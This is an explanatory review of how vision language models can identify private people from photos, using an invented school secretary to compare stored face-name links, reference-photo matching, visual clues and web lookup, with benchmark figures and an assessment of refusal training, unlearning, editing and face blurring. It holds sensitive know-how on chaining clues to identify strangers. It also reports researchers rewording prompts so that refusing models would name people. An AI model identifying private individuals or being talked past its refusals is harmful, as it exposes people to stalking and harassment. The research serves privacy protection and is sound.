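# Removing the ability of vision language models to identify private individuals from images

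## What does it take for a model to identify someone in a photo?

A vision language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read documents, answer questions about charts and operate software from screenshots. Some VLMs can also name a person in a photograph or supply facts about them. This is mostly a convenience when the person is a film star, but it could let any stranger with a phone identify a private individual, meaning someone with no public role whose name and face rarely appear together in public.

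Anthropic and OpenAI prohibit the use of their models to identify people from photos and state that the models will refuse (Webster and Furon, 2025, *Multi-modal Identity Extraction*). But a model that refuses may still be able to identify the person, so researchers have tried to remove this ability by changing the training data or altering the trained model. Whether this can work depends on how a model identifies someone in a photo, which it can do in several ways.

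An invented example helps to distinguish them. Moira Tansley is the secretary of Holmbeck Primary, a small school. Her bowls club's website has a photo of her holding a cup, captioned "Moira Tansley, winner of the ladies' singles". There is little else about her online. A man on a train takes her picture and asks a VLM who she is.

### From pixels to words

Most VLMs have three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, a connector converts those lists into the format the language model uses, and the language model writes the answer. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) credits LLaVA, an open model from 2023, with making this design standard.

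The encoder starts by cutting the image into small squares, called patches. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained their models on images of 224 by 224 pixels with patches of 14 by 14, which gives 16 × 16 = 256 patches. A face that takes up a quarter of the image's width and a quarter of its height covers about sixteen of them. They later doubled the resolution because reading text and charts needs finer detail. For each patch, the encoder computes a vector (a list of numbers) that also draws on the other patches, so the vectors for the patches covering a face can carry information about the whole face.

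The connector is small. In Qwen3-VL, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, it is a two-layer network that merges each two-by-two block of patch vectors into a single "visual token", according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). The visual tokens then go into the language model's input like words, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains for the previous Qwen generation. The language model uses the visual tokens and the user's question together to write its answer one token at a time.

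A VLM names a person through the same process it uses to generate a description such as "a woman in a green coat". If it outputs "Moira Tansley", something in the weights, the prompt or a tool's output made those words likely. It can produce a wrong name just as fluently. Unlike a VLM, a conventional face recognition system has a gallery of face templates with names attached. A face template is a list of numbers that allows one face to be compared with another. The system computes a template for the face in the photo and searches the gallery for a match.

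It is also hard to predict which part of a model would hold a link between a face and a name. The Qwen team first trained the connector alone, on about 67 billion tokens, with the encoder and language model frozen. They then unfroze everything and trained on about a trillion more tokens, so whatever the model learned about particular people could be stored in any of the three parts. Brown and colleagues describe most current models as using a pretrained encoder, but Kimi K3's encoder was trained from scratch together with its language model. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) discusses two systems, Gemma 4 12B Unified and Inkling, that have no image encoder and take in image patches directly. Removing faces by modifying the encoder would therefore not be possible in these systems.

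### How a caption ties a face to a name

The best-known way to train an image encoder is OpenAI's CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet, without labelling any by hand. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into one vector. Training takes a batch of $N$ image–text pairs and scores every image against every text. It then adjusts both encoders to raise the $N$ scores for images and texts that occurred together and lower the other $N^2 - N$.

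The score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles), multiplied by a scaling factor that the model also learns. If $s_{ij}$ is the scaled score of image $i$ with text $j$, the loss for image $i$ is

$$-\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}}}$$

and an equivalent term for each text runs over all the images. The final loss averages the two. It is small only when each image scores much higher with its own caption than with any other caption in the batch. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768.

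When the bowls club photo is in such a batch, the model at first matches it to its caption mostly by broad features. Grass, a woman and a cup fit "winner" and "ladies' singles" better than they fit 32,767 captions about other things. But some batches will contain other bowls champions with nearly identical captions. Then the name distinguishes this caption from the others, and the woman is the part of the picture that goes with the name. Training nudges the vector for her photo toward the vector for "Moira Tansley". This can happen without anyone intending it, because the loss function is the same for learning which face goes with a name as for learning which dogs go with the word "whippet".

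One photo among 400 million changes the model only slightly, and famous people appear in many more photos, partly because of how Radford and colleagues gathered their data. They searched for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, and included up to 20,000 pairs for each query. The queries included the titles of Wikipedia articles above a certain search volume, so the name of a celebrity with a popular article could be a query. Moira Tansley's photo would be included only because its caption happened to contain an ordinary word like "winner".

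Radford and colleagues tested how well CLIP could match celebrities' faces to their names without being trained on a face recognition dataset. They suggested that more powerful models would need fewer images of each person to do this.

CLIP cannot write a name, so someone has to supply candidates. *Does CLIP Know My Face?* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2022) inserted 1,000 names into phrases such as "a photo of [name]" and took the name that scored highest with the picture. A VLM that uses CLIP's image encoder normally omits the text encoder, and so loses what that encoder learned about names. It keeps an image encoder that has had some training in telling people apart. The language model can then learn to attach names when the VLM is trained on captioned images.

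### Four routes to Moira Tansley

Suppose the man uploads his picture with only the words "Who is this?", and the picture shows little besides Moira Tansley's face. The model can then answer correctly only if its weights store an association between her face and her name or some fact about her. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson et al., 2025) traces how a photo like hers gets into training data. Somebody at the club uploads it with alt-text, a written description for people who cannot see the image. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the web, copies the page. The curators of CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion image–text pairs, extracted image addresses and alt-text from Common Crawl's snapshots of 2014 to 2022 and used the alt-text as captions. They released a table of addresses and captions, so each developer who uses the dataset downloads the image again from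 its original website. Tansley takes no part in these steps and would have little reason to suspect them.

A model can also form a stored association after its original training. *DP^2-VL* (2026) considers an attacker who collects someone's private photographs and fine-tunes a VLM on them, which means training the finished model a little further. The dataset built to study this has about 25 images per person, and plenty of people have that many photos of a neighbour or a former partner.

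Linking a face to a name is separate from having facts about the person. *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2025) builds this distinction into its test questions. A model might have learned the club's results from text, and so connect "Moira Tansley" with the ladies' singles, but be unable to name her from her face.

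The man has an easier way if he already suspects who she is. He can put the club's captioned photo into the prompt next to his own and ask whether they show the same woman. The caption supplies the name, so the model needs no stored association and only has to compare two faces. He can also include many staff photos, because Qwen3-VL accepts prompts of up to 256,000 tokens that mix images and text.

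If a woman in a photo is wearing a lanyard that reads "M. Tansley, School Office", a model that can read small print can get her first initial and surname without using her face, so blurring her face would not prevent this. VLM developers put great effort into teaching models to read text. The Qwen team collected 30 million samples for this and synthesised about as many again. Other clues are less direct. A crest on a jumper can point to a school and a station sign to a town. A small school may well have only one secretary, so knowing the school and her job could be enough to identify her. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP picked up some ability to read text and guess locations just from learning to match images with captions.

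Finally, the model may have tools. Many VLMs now work as agents that can search the web or operate a browser, and the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes training data for this. Such a model can submit the man's photo to an image search service, or search for a description of the crest, and read the pages it finds. Databases that would make face lookup easy exist. For example, Clearview AI scraped photos from social media to build a face recognition service.

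In practice, a model combines these routes. It recognizes the school from the crest, searches for the school and finds a staff page, then identifies Moira Tansley by comparing the photo with the picture on that page. The model never had any stored information about her, and most of the steps look like ordinary research.

### Matching, naming and describing

Verification means deciding whether two pictures show the same person, while identification means finding out who someone is among many possible people. NIST, the US standards agency that tests face recognition software, calls these one-to-one and one-to-many matching. Unlocking a phone is an example of verification, and searching a database for a person of interest is an example of identification. In a dedicated verification system, according to NIST, software computes a template from each image and a comparator turns the two templates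 into a score. The system's owner chooses the threshold above which the score counts as a match. A VLM's user gets only a sentence saying yes or no, without a score or a threshold that anybody chose.

Verification becomes identification when it is repeated across many people. If the man compares his photo with forty staff portraits and keeps the best match, he has searched a gallery of forty. If each comparison has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false match and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match over forty comparisons is roughly one in twenty-five. Webster and Furon similarly observe that CLIP can be used both for verification and for closed-set identification, where the right name is known to be on the list. It would be difficult to build a model that can do one but not the other.

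Identifying people is also different from describing them. NIST tests the two in separate programmes, one for recognising who is in an image and another for analysing what it shows, such as a person's approximate age. "A woman of about sixty with short grey hair and glasses" describes Moira Tansley without identifying her. In *Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity Dataset*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) want a model to still be able to describe her this way after it has lost her name, address and medical details. They argue that the user can see her face anyway, and that removing visual attributes could badly damage the model's vision in general. The distinction is clear enough in most cases, but a model can identify someone without naming them, for example by calling Tansley "the secretary at Holmbeck Primary".

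### What each intervention changes

Common interventions target whether a model answers or whether it stores the association between a face and a name. A model that does not answer may still store the association. These interventions mostly don't affect the abilities to match faces or look a person up, which a model may still have even if it stores nothing.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline a kind of request, whether or not it could answer. Developers train the model on examples that pair questions about someone's identity with responses such as "I cannot answer that." The training could cover all four routes, provided the model treats the request as one to refuse, but it leaves the underlying abilities in place.

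Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The forget set is the data to be removed, and the retain set is the data whose knowledge the model should keep. The standard for success is a model retrained without the forget set. Ma and colleagues call retraining the most effective method but unrealistic to repeat for every request. Unlearning could block only the stored association.

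Model editing changes selected weights or internal activations to alter one fact or behaviour. For example, an edit could remove the link between Moira Tansley's face and her name. A much broader edit might weaken the model's ability to compare faces, but it could also harm every other task that depends on telling people apart.

Filtering the training data is meant to keep a model from learning to link faces with names. Hintersdorf and colleagues describe how the makers of Conceptual Captions, a dataset of about three million web images, replaced names in captions with general words such as "actor". CommonPool's download script blurs the faces it detects unless the user turns that off.

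The table shows what each intervention could block if it worked perfectly.

| Intervention | Stored association | Reference photo in the prompt | Clues in the picture | Lookup with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Withholds the answer; the link remains | Yes, if the model declines | Yes, if the model declines | Yes, if the model declines |
| Unlearning | Yes, for people in the forget set | No | No | No |
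| Model editing | Yes, for the people it targets | Only with a broad edit to face comparison | No | No |
| Training data filtering | Yes, by keeping the link from forming | Only if it leaves the model poor at faces generally | No | No |

Lookup also depends on controls outside the model. A developer can choose not to give the model image search, and a search company can decline to match faces. Webster and Furon report that Google's reverse image search now usually limits its results when the query is a picture of a person's face.

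## How well can these models compare faces?

A VLM has to compare faces accurately to pick Moira Tansley out of the forty portraits on her school's staff page, or to check her against a reference photo. The published figures cover older models, most of them open, so they may understate what the best models can do now.

### Commercial models

*MLLM-based Textual Explanations for Face Comparison* (Sony, Jain and Ross, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 10,000 pairs of photos from IJB-S, a dataset with surveillance images and extreme head angles. Half the pairs showed the same person. A commercial face recognition system accepted 99.69% of these as matches and rejected every pair of strangers. The prompts for GPT-4o and Gemini included scores and verdicts from dedicated face recognition software. With this help, Gemini accepted 95.9% of the same-person pairs and rejected 91.2% of the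 pairs of strangers, while GPT-4o accepted 75.1% and rejected 98.6%. With the scores but not the verdicts, GPT-4o accepted 69.0% of the same-person pairs and rejected 76.9% of the pairs of strangers.

Sony and colleagues found that the reasons the models gave for their answers often cited facial features that nobody could verify from the photos, even when the answer was right. A user therefore can't rely on a detailed explanation to tell a good match from a bad one.

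An earlier study from the same group, *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues, 2025), tested GPT-4o on 200 pairs of photos from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard collection of photos from the web. AdaFace, a dedicated face recognition model, had got half of these pairs wrong, sometimes because of a badly cropped image. Asked neutrally whether the two photos showed the same person, without another model's result, GPT-4o got all 200 right. When the prompt mentioned a similarity score from an unnamed face recognition model, it got 150 right. When the prompt named AdaFace, gave its result and asked for an explanation, GPT-4o got only 116 right, mostly because it repeated AdaFace's mistakes. So if the man on the train asks "This is Moira Tansley, isn't it?", he may get a yes whoever is in the photo.

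Sony and colleagues then picked 4,000 pairs from IJB-S that were hard for AdaFace: 2,000 of the same person with low similarity scores and 2,000 of different people with high scores. GPT-4o was right on 80.65% of the same-person pairs and 68.25% of the different-person pairs, counting the 221 pairs it declined to judge as errors. Grok-4 was right on 91.30% of the same-person pairs but only 25.90% of the different-person pairs, because it accepted about three-quarters of the lookalikes as the same person. Ordinary strangers would be easier to tell apart, but a large enough collection of photos will contain lookalikes.

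Newer studies still use older models. *Balancing Foundation Models and Trait-Specific Learning for Forehead-Crease Recognition* (2026), from October, used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and compared only people's forehead creases.

### A yes-or-no test of open models

*Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025), from the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland, is the broadest comparison. The researchers showed 27 open VLMs two face images at a time and asked a yes-or-no question: were both images of the same person? Each dataset had 6,000 pairs, half of the same person and half of different people, so guessing would score about 50%. The researchers left out commercial models because of the datasets' licences.

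The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the VLMs and for IResNet-50, a network trained specifically for face recognition. AgeDB-30 pairs photos of people taken up to thirty years apart, and CPLFW pairs photos with different head poses. The average covers the three datasets in the table and three more.

| Model | LFW | AgeDB-30 | CPLFW | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
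| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 |
| InternVL3-8B | 87.92 | 52.27 | 72.30 | 72.10 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 79.32 | 59.07 | 66.15 | 70.29 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.48 | 59.07 | 73.43 | 76.60 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 93.28 | 66.03 | 75.28 | 81.10 |
| IResNet-50 | 99.83 | 98.28 | 92.08 | 97.31 |

Qwen2-VL-7B did best among the VLMs. It scored 93.28% on LFW, compared with 99.83% for the specialised network, which means it made about forty times as many errors. On pairs with a thirty-year age gap, it was right only two times in three. Larger and newer models did not always score better. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL did worse than the 7-billion-parameter version, and both did worse than the older Qwen2-VL-7B.

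Nine of the 27 models averaged within half a percentage point of chance. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored exactly 50.00% on all six datasets, which is what a model would get by giving the same answer every time. But its image encoder did much better when tested separately. Sony and colleagues took the image encoders out of several open models and compared the vectors they produced for each photo, using a threshold that wrongly matched only one in 10,000 pairs of strangers. On tightly cropped LFW photos, LLaVA-1.5-7B's encoder still matched 63.48% of the same-person pairs. The full model failed to use the information its encoder had captured, perhaps because it was bad at handling two images in one prompt. A test that relies on a model's answers can therefore underestimate what someone with access to its weights could do.

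The models' scores on LFW may also be higher than they would be on photos of private individuals. Marshalkin (2026), in *Position*, notes that LFW, AgeDB-30 and another of the benchmark's datasets contain photos of public figures. A model that recognises the same actor in both pictures can answer "yes" without comparing the faces closely, which it couldn't do with a private individual such as Moira Tansley.

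### Why multiple-choice scores are different

FaceXBench, another benchmark from 2025, gives very different numbers for some of the same models. *FaceLLM* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) reproduces results in which Qwen2-VL-7B scores 57.88% on face recognition, GPT-4o 55.62%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 70.00% and humans 65.50%. Random choice scores 26.88% on these questions, so Qwen2-VL-7B performs well above chance.

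FaceXBench scores aren't comparable with verification scores, even after adjusting for guessing, because the tasks differ. FaceXBench uses multiple-choice questions, which can involve several images, and a model may be able to find the right option among four by ruling out the other three. A verification test requires a decision on a single pair of images. FaceXBench's face recognition score also includes very low-resolution faces and celebrity identification, so a model can gain points for knowing who an actor is. A multiple-choice score also provides no false match rate, the share of pairs of strangers that a system accepts as the same person, and without that rate nobody can work out how the model would perform on a gallery. Face-Human-Bench is similarly broad, covering tasks such as recognising expressions and detecting fake faces as well as identity.

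### Different people and different cameras

Accuracy varies with who is in the photos. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2026) asked nine open models to rate from 0 to 100 how likely two images were to show the same person. It discarded one model because it only ever gave two different scores. For the rest, it reported the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the score threshold where a model wrongly accepts different people as often as it wrongly rejects the same person. Guessing gives 50%.

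On Racial Faces in-the-Wild (RFW), which has 6,000 pairs of faces for each of four ethnic groups, all eight remaining models did worst on African faces. Qwen2-VL-7B had an equal error rate of 39.63% for African faces and 24.40% for Asian faces. FaceLLM-8B, a model adapted for describing faces, had the lowest error overall. But with the same threshold for every group, its false match rate (how often it judged two different people to be the same person) was nearly five times as high in one group as in another.

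The Idiap benchmark also used RFW. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel found that Qwen2-VL-7B correctly judged 60.40% of the African pairs and 76.68% of the Caucasian ones, while the specialised network scored between 97.73% and 99.33% for every group. Both studies found poor accuracy on African faces, but they differ on which group had the highest accuracy. They used the same dataset and several of the same models, so one of them may have mislabelled a column.

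The pattern was different again on IJB-C, another dataset that Öztürk and colleagues used, where five of the eight models had their highest error rate on Caucasian faces and the gap between men and women was never more than four percentage points. Errors were also much rarer. Qwen2-VL-7B's overall error rate was 8.54%, compared with 34.39% on RFW. Öztürk and colleagues attribute the lower error rates to IJB-C having about twenty photos or video frames per person, since averaging the scores evens out individual mistakes. The datasets differ in other ways too, but if this explanation is right, someone with a dozen photos of a neighbour could get much better results than the tests on single pairs of photos suggest.

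Matching faces is harder when the two images come from different types of camera. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models for Heterogeneous Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel, 2026) tested how well nine open models match ordinary colour photos with infrared and thermal images. Each test used 1,000 pairs of images showing the same person and 1,000 showing different people. Qwen3-VL-8B had an equal error rate of 2.90% with near-infrared images, which look much like black-and-white photos, 12.10% with short-wave infrared and 28.80% with thermal images. A small dedicated model trained for such comparisons had rates of 0.00%, 0.20% and 5.80%. Showing Qwen3-VL one correct match and one correct non-match beforehand didn't help, and raised its near-infrared error rate to 8.80%.

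The near-infrared test also gives some idea of progress. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a much older model, performed at chance, while InternVL3-9B had an equal error rate of 7.93%. None of these models were trained specifically for face recognition.

### From one pair to ten thousand

An accuracy of 93.28% sounds high enough to identify people, but a search involves many comparisons. Suppose the man compares his photo with a gallery of 10,000 strangers, and suppose that the model's errors fall evenly on same-person pairs and pairs of strangers. It then wrongly accepts 6.72% of strangers, and the expected number of false matches is

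$$10{,}000 \times 0.0672 = 672.$$

At the specialised network's accuracy of 99.83%, the expected number of false matches is 17. If the gallery also contains Moira Tansley, the VLM will probably accept her photo too, but she will be one of more than 670 candidates. The benchmark reports only overall accuracy, so errors may be unevenly split between false matches and missed ones. A model that accepted pairs as readily as Grok-4 accepted lookalikes would produce many more false matches, and a stricter one would produce fewer but miss Tansley more often.

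For the school's staff page, with Tansley and 39 colleagues in the gallery, the same calculation gives only between two and three false matches. The man has seen her, so he can pick her out of four faces himself. If a name badge or job title has already narrowed the choice to two people, a model that is right 93% of the time is very useful. VLMs are therefore poor tools for searching a country, but may be good enough to identify someone once other clues have narrowed the candidates.

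Systems built for face recognition use stricter thresholds than the calculation assumes. Marshalkin lists some requirements for one-to-one checks. NIST's identity guidelines for US federal systems and the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies consumer devices, both allow one false match in 10,000. The EU's border system allows one in 2,000 and must wrongly reject fewer than 1% of genuine travellers. A gallery of 10,000 strangers would produce one false match at the first rate and five at the second.

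VLMs lose most of their usefulness at such thresholds. On IJB-C, Qwen2-VL-7B recognised 60.38% of same-person pairs when Öztürk and colleagues allowed one false match in 100, but only 25.87% when they allowed one in 1,000. Sony and colleagues report that the face recognition model AdaFace recognised over 99% of same-person pairs on LFW with one false match allowed in 10,000. The gap is large, although the datasets differ and LFW is an easy one.

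Human examiners also make mistakes when they check the candidates. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) describes an experiment in which professional examiners looked at the eight most similar passport photos from a gallery of more than a million. They detected the right person only about 70% of the time. Better software can make this job harder, because the wrong candidates look more like the person being searched for. In the case of Robert Williams, whom police in Michigan wrongly arrested, the examiner chose the ninth image in a list of 243.

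VLMs are also slow. Öztürk and colleagues needed about twenty days on a high-end GPU to run each model on 10,000 comparisons, many of which involved dozens of image pairs. Someone with the weights of an open model could avoid this by using only its image encoder to compute one vector per photo, then comparing the vectors as if they were face templates. But a dedicated face recognition model would be far more accurate. On a dataset of 50,000 people, Sony and colleagues found that the best general encoder matched 50.21% of same-person pairs at a false match rate of one in 10,000, while AdaFace, a face recognition model, matched 99.29%.

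### Why face comparison is hard to remove

A broad edit to a model's ability to compare faces would put other abilities at risk. To compare faces, a model needs details such as the shape of the eyes, the line of the jaw and the marks on the skin, and it needs many of the same details to describe someone, read their expression or estimate their age. People also use VLMs to tell individuals apart without identifying them, for example to follow a character through a film or count the different people in a set of photos.

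FaceLLM shows that training a model to describe faces in more detail can also make it slightly better at comparing them. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel took 10,954 face images and had ChatGPT answer eight questions about each, covering subjects like facial structure, skin texture and expression. They then fine-tuned InternVL3 on these answers, keeping the image encoder frozen. The training data never indicated whether two photos showed the same person, yet in the Idiap benchmark the 8-billion-parameter version improved from 87.92% to 90.65% on LFW, and from 72.10% to 73.99% on average.

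Even models not trained specifically on faces learn much of what they need to compare them. Marshalkin took a network trained to sort ordinary photos into the categories of ImageNet, a standard image dataset, and used its vectors to match faces. At a false match rate of 1 in 100, it missed 76% of same-person pairs on LFW. Marshalkin then left the network unchanged and used a large face recognition dataset to train a small add-on to pick out the features that distinguish people, which reduced the miss rate to 9%. For DINOv3, a general-purpose image encoder, the miss rate fell from 37% to 3%. Removing face comparison from a model's answers might therefore leave enough detail in the encoder for someone with the weights to restore it.

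However, the recovered ability didn't come from the original network alone, because the add-on learned from a great many labelled faces. Even after the extra training, DINOv3 missed 68% of same-person pairs with age gaps of up to thirty years. Some small networks built to estimate age or recognise emotions stayed poor at matching even with an add-on. Marshalkin, who works for a company that sells age estimation software, argues from such results that age estimators cannot identify people. If so, a model can do some useful things with faces without being able to compare them well. But each of those networks does one narrow job, while a VLM has to answer any question a user asks about a picture. None of these studies tried to remove face comparison from a VLM and measure what else it lost.

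A successful removal would also have to deal with cues outside the face. When Sony and colleagues used looser crops of the LFW photos, which included hair, ears, shoulders and some background, one version of CLIP's encoder matched 81.73% of same-person pairs, up from 64.97% with tighter crops, at a false match rate of one in 10,000. A model that could not compare faces at all could still match the woman on the train to the woman on the staff page by her haircut, glasses and green coat.

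## Do models learn private people's names, and can cleaner training data prevent it?

A model could train on Moira Tansley's captioned photo without learning her name. To measure how often models do learn names, Hintersdorf and colleagues built a membership inference test for CLIP, which checks whether a particular person was in the training data. The tester gives CLIP some photos of the person and a list of 1,000 names that includes the real one, and CLIP chooses a name for each photo. The test repeats this with 21 phrasings of the prompt. If, for at least one phrasing, CLIP chooses the real name for more photos than any other name, the test counts the person as present in the training data.

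The researchers first tested models trained on LAION-400M, a public dataset of 400 million image–text pairs. They had trouble finding people who weren't in it. All 507 actors they looked up appeared in its captions, so they added 18 less widely known European actors, and ten of those appeared too. They then kept only people who appeared fewer than 300 times. With 30 photos of each person, the test detected at least about 70% of the 144 people who were present, depending on the model, and wrongly flagged none of the eight who were absent.

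That control group had only eight people. Webster and Furon repeated the test on a larger dataset, LAION-2B, with about 1,000 people they counted as absent, and the test performed worse. When it was allowed to wrongly flag 1% of the absent people, it detected roughly half of those who were present. They suspected that some of the model's correct answers were demographic guesses. If only a few of the 1,000 names suit an older British woman, a model might choose "Moira Tansley" without ever having seen her.

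Hintersdorf and colleagues also trained small models to control how many photos of each person the training data contained. They started with the 2.8 million image-caption pairs of Conceptual Captions, whose makers had removed the names, and added captioned photos of 100 actors. With 75 photos per actor, the test detected over 95% of them and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of another 100 actors whose photos had not been added. It detected about two-thirds with ten photos per actor and 24.9% with one.

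One captioned photo can therefore be enough, at least in a small model. A large model is probably less of a danger to Tansley, because the small models went through their training data, including each "single" photo, 50 times, and few other names competed with the added ones. In the largest LAION-400M model, the test could detect three in five people only once they had 25 to 50 photos each.

### Getting a name from a face

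The man on the train has no name to test. Webster and Furon's main experiment is closer to his situation, because it starts with photos alone. They took about 8,000 people from VGGFace2, a dataset with several hundred photos of the average person, and mixed their names with about a million others from Wikipedia's pages on living people. CLIP scored the names against each photo, and the researchers counted how often each name came first. They accepted the leading name only if it was far enough ahead of the runner-up:

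$$\frac{f_{\text{first}}}{f_{\text{second}}} > \tau$$

Here $f$ is how often a name came first and $\tau$ is a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer names but raises precision, the share of accepted names that are correct. The table shows the percentage of names each LAION-2B model yielded at two precision levels.

| CLIP model | 99.5% precision, all photos | 99.5% precision, ten photos | 95% precision, all photos | 95% precision, ten photos |
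|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-G-14 | 32.53 | 18.65 | 47.42 | 41.68 |
| ViT-B-32 | 23.24 | 3.02 | 41.91 | 34.20 |
| EVA-14 | 21.78 | 0.03 | 44.27 | 41.05 |
| ConvNeXt-XXL | 15.85 | 1.39 | 41.79 | 34.07 |
| ViT-H-14 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 38.55 | 29.96 |

The most exposed model revealed nearly a third of the names with almost no errors, although a random guess from the list would be right only about once in a million tries. Models with low numbers in the 99.5% columns can still reveal many names at 95%. ViT-H-14 revealed 0.65% of names at 99.5% and 38.55% at 95%, probably because a few confident mistakes are enough to break the stricter limit. Webster and Furon found no clear relationship between a model's size and how many names it revealed.

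The researchers also tested VLMs, which can write names without being given a list. They used one photo each of 4,000 people, worded their requests so that models that normally decline to name people would answer, and collected roughly ten guesses per person. GPT-4o's guesses included the right name for 52.51% of people, Gemini 1.5 Pro's for 33.48%, Qwen2-72B's for 22.83% and Pixtral-12B's for 8.40%. Although GPT-4o usually refuses to name people, it had evidently stored many associations between faces and names.

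However, a list of ten guesses doesn't identify anybody, even if one of them is right. Webster and Furon used a CLIP model to compare the guesses with 10,000 other names and kept only the confident matches. At 95% precision, GPT-4o's score fell to 22.25%. The check works only if CLIP has also learned the person's face, so the lower score partly depends on which faces CLIP has learned.

We can learn little about private individuals from these results. Few people without a public role have several hundred photos of themselves in a research dataset. Webster and Furon also counted someone as present in the training data only if their name occurred more than ten times in LAION-2B's captions. They put everyone else in the absent group and treated any name the attack gave for someone in that group as a false positive, even if it was correct. Tansley has only one caption, so if she had been in the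 study, naming her correctly would have counted as a false positive.

There is an ethical reason for the gap. Hintersdorf and colleagues used celebrities partly because experimenting on private individuals could itself violate their privacy.

### How many photos does it take?

*Unmasking Face Embeddings* (Rubab, Tong and Ross, 2026) comes closest to measuring how often a model can name rarely pictured people. It tested CLIP on people from LFW and grouped the results by how many photos of each person LFW contains. CLIP named 16.0% of people with one photo, 39.4% of those with four to ten, and 87.1% of those with more than fifty. But a politician who appears once in LFW may appear on thousands of web pages, so the 16.0% is probably far too high for someone whose only captioned photo is on a bowls club's website.

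A real search also has to handle people who are not on the list of names. Rubab and colleagues tested this with celebrities. When everyone's name was on the list, CLIP got 88.7% right. When half the people were missing from the list and CLIP was allowed to wrongly name only 1% of them, it correctly named 55.5% of the rest. Tansley has no Wikipedia article, so a list like Webster and Furon's would not include her. Someone trying to identify her would have to use a staff directory or a membership list.

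Research on image generators tests the reverse, giving a model a name and looking at the face it draws. *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) estimated that Stable Diffusion needs between 200 and 600 training images of a person or art style before it can produce a recognisable imitation. The study compared people who already differed in how often they appeared in the data, because training a new model for every count would have cost too much.

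*NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested four image generators on the names of 1,269 people with Wikipedia articles, from the very famous to the obscure. In all four, the generated faces tended to look more like the real person the more views that person's article had, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.53. The paper also tested invented names that resembled the real ones, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. For the tenth of people whose articles had the fewest views, who were still notable enough for Wikipedia, the paper's method could barely distinguish the faces generated for real names from those generated for invented ones.

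A threshold of hundreds of images doesn't necessarily contradict the 24.9% that Hintersdorf and colleagues detected after one photo, because the tasks are very different. A model may have learned enough to pick "Moira Tansley" over 999 other names but still be far from able to draw her face. Writing her name with no list to choose from is probably between the two in difficulty.

Counts based on captions are also rough. Verma and colleagues found that the person or style a caption mentions is in the image only about 60% of the time, so eleven captions that mention a person might mean six or seven photos of them.

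A large model trained on a single photo of Tansley would therefore probably fail to name her. But web datasets contain so many private people that even a low rate of identification could affect many of them. Hong and colleagues estimate that at least 136,000 images in CommonPool show the résumés of real people with some online presence. Many of the 168 they checked by hand included the applicant's photo and contact details.

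### Blurring faces

CommonPool blurs faces by default to try to deal with this. *DataComp* (2023), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports that models trained with and without blurring had almost the same general performance.

Webster and Furon tested whether the blurring had worked. They ran their attack on two CLIP models trained on blurred DataComp images and, for comparison, on one trained on unblurred LAION-2B images. They used three versions of the VGGFace2 photos: the originals, which include a small area around the head; tight crops of the face; and the originals with the face heavily blurred. The table shows the percentage of names extracted at 95% precision.

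| CLIP model | Faces blurred in training | Original photo | Tight face crop | Face blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-G-14 (LAION-2B) | No | 44.78 | 25.91 | 0.03 |
| ViT-L-14 (DataComp) | Yes | 36.25 | 2.11 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B-16 (DataComp) | Yes | 6.14 | 6.14 | 0.51 |

ViT-L-14 still revealed more than a third of the names. The paper's main results give 24.92% for this model, and Webster and Furon don't explain the difference. They conclude that the blurring was probably too weak, but add that the model also seems to use features outside the face.

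The tight crops suggest that those other features mattered a great deal. Cropping reduced the number of people the unblurred model could name by about two-fifths, but it reduced the number ViT-L-14 could name by 94%. If ViT-L-14 had learned faces from images that escaped the blurring, the two models should have had similar drops. It more likely learned what surrounds a famous face, such as a hairstyle, a collar or a stage background, from thousands of captioned photos in which only the face was blurred.

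That account can't be complete either, because ViT-L-14 yielded almost nothing when the face was blurred but the hair and clothing were still visible. It may have needed the face together with the hair and clothing. It was also trained on blurred faces, so a tight crop of a sharp face would be an unusual image for it, which might have lowered its score for reasons unrelated to identity. ViT-B-16, by contrast, did just as well on the tight crops as on the originals, so it must have learned something about faces themselves. However, its two scores match to the second decimal, which is odd, and one of them may be a copying error.

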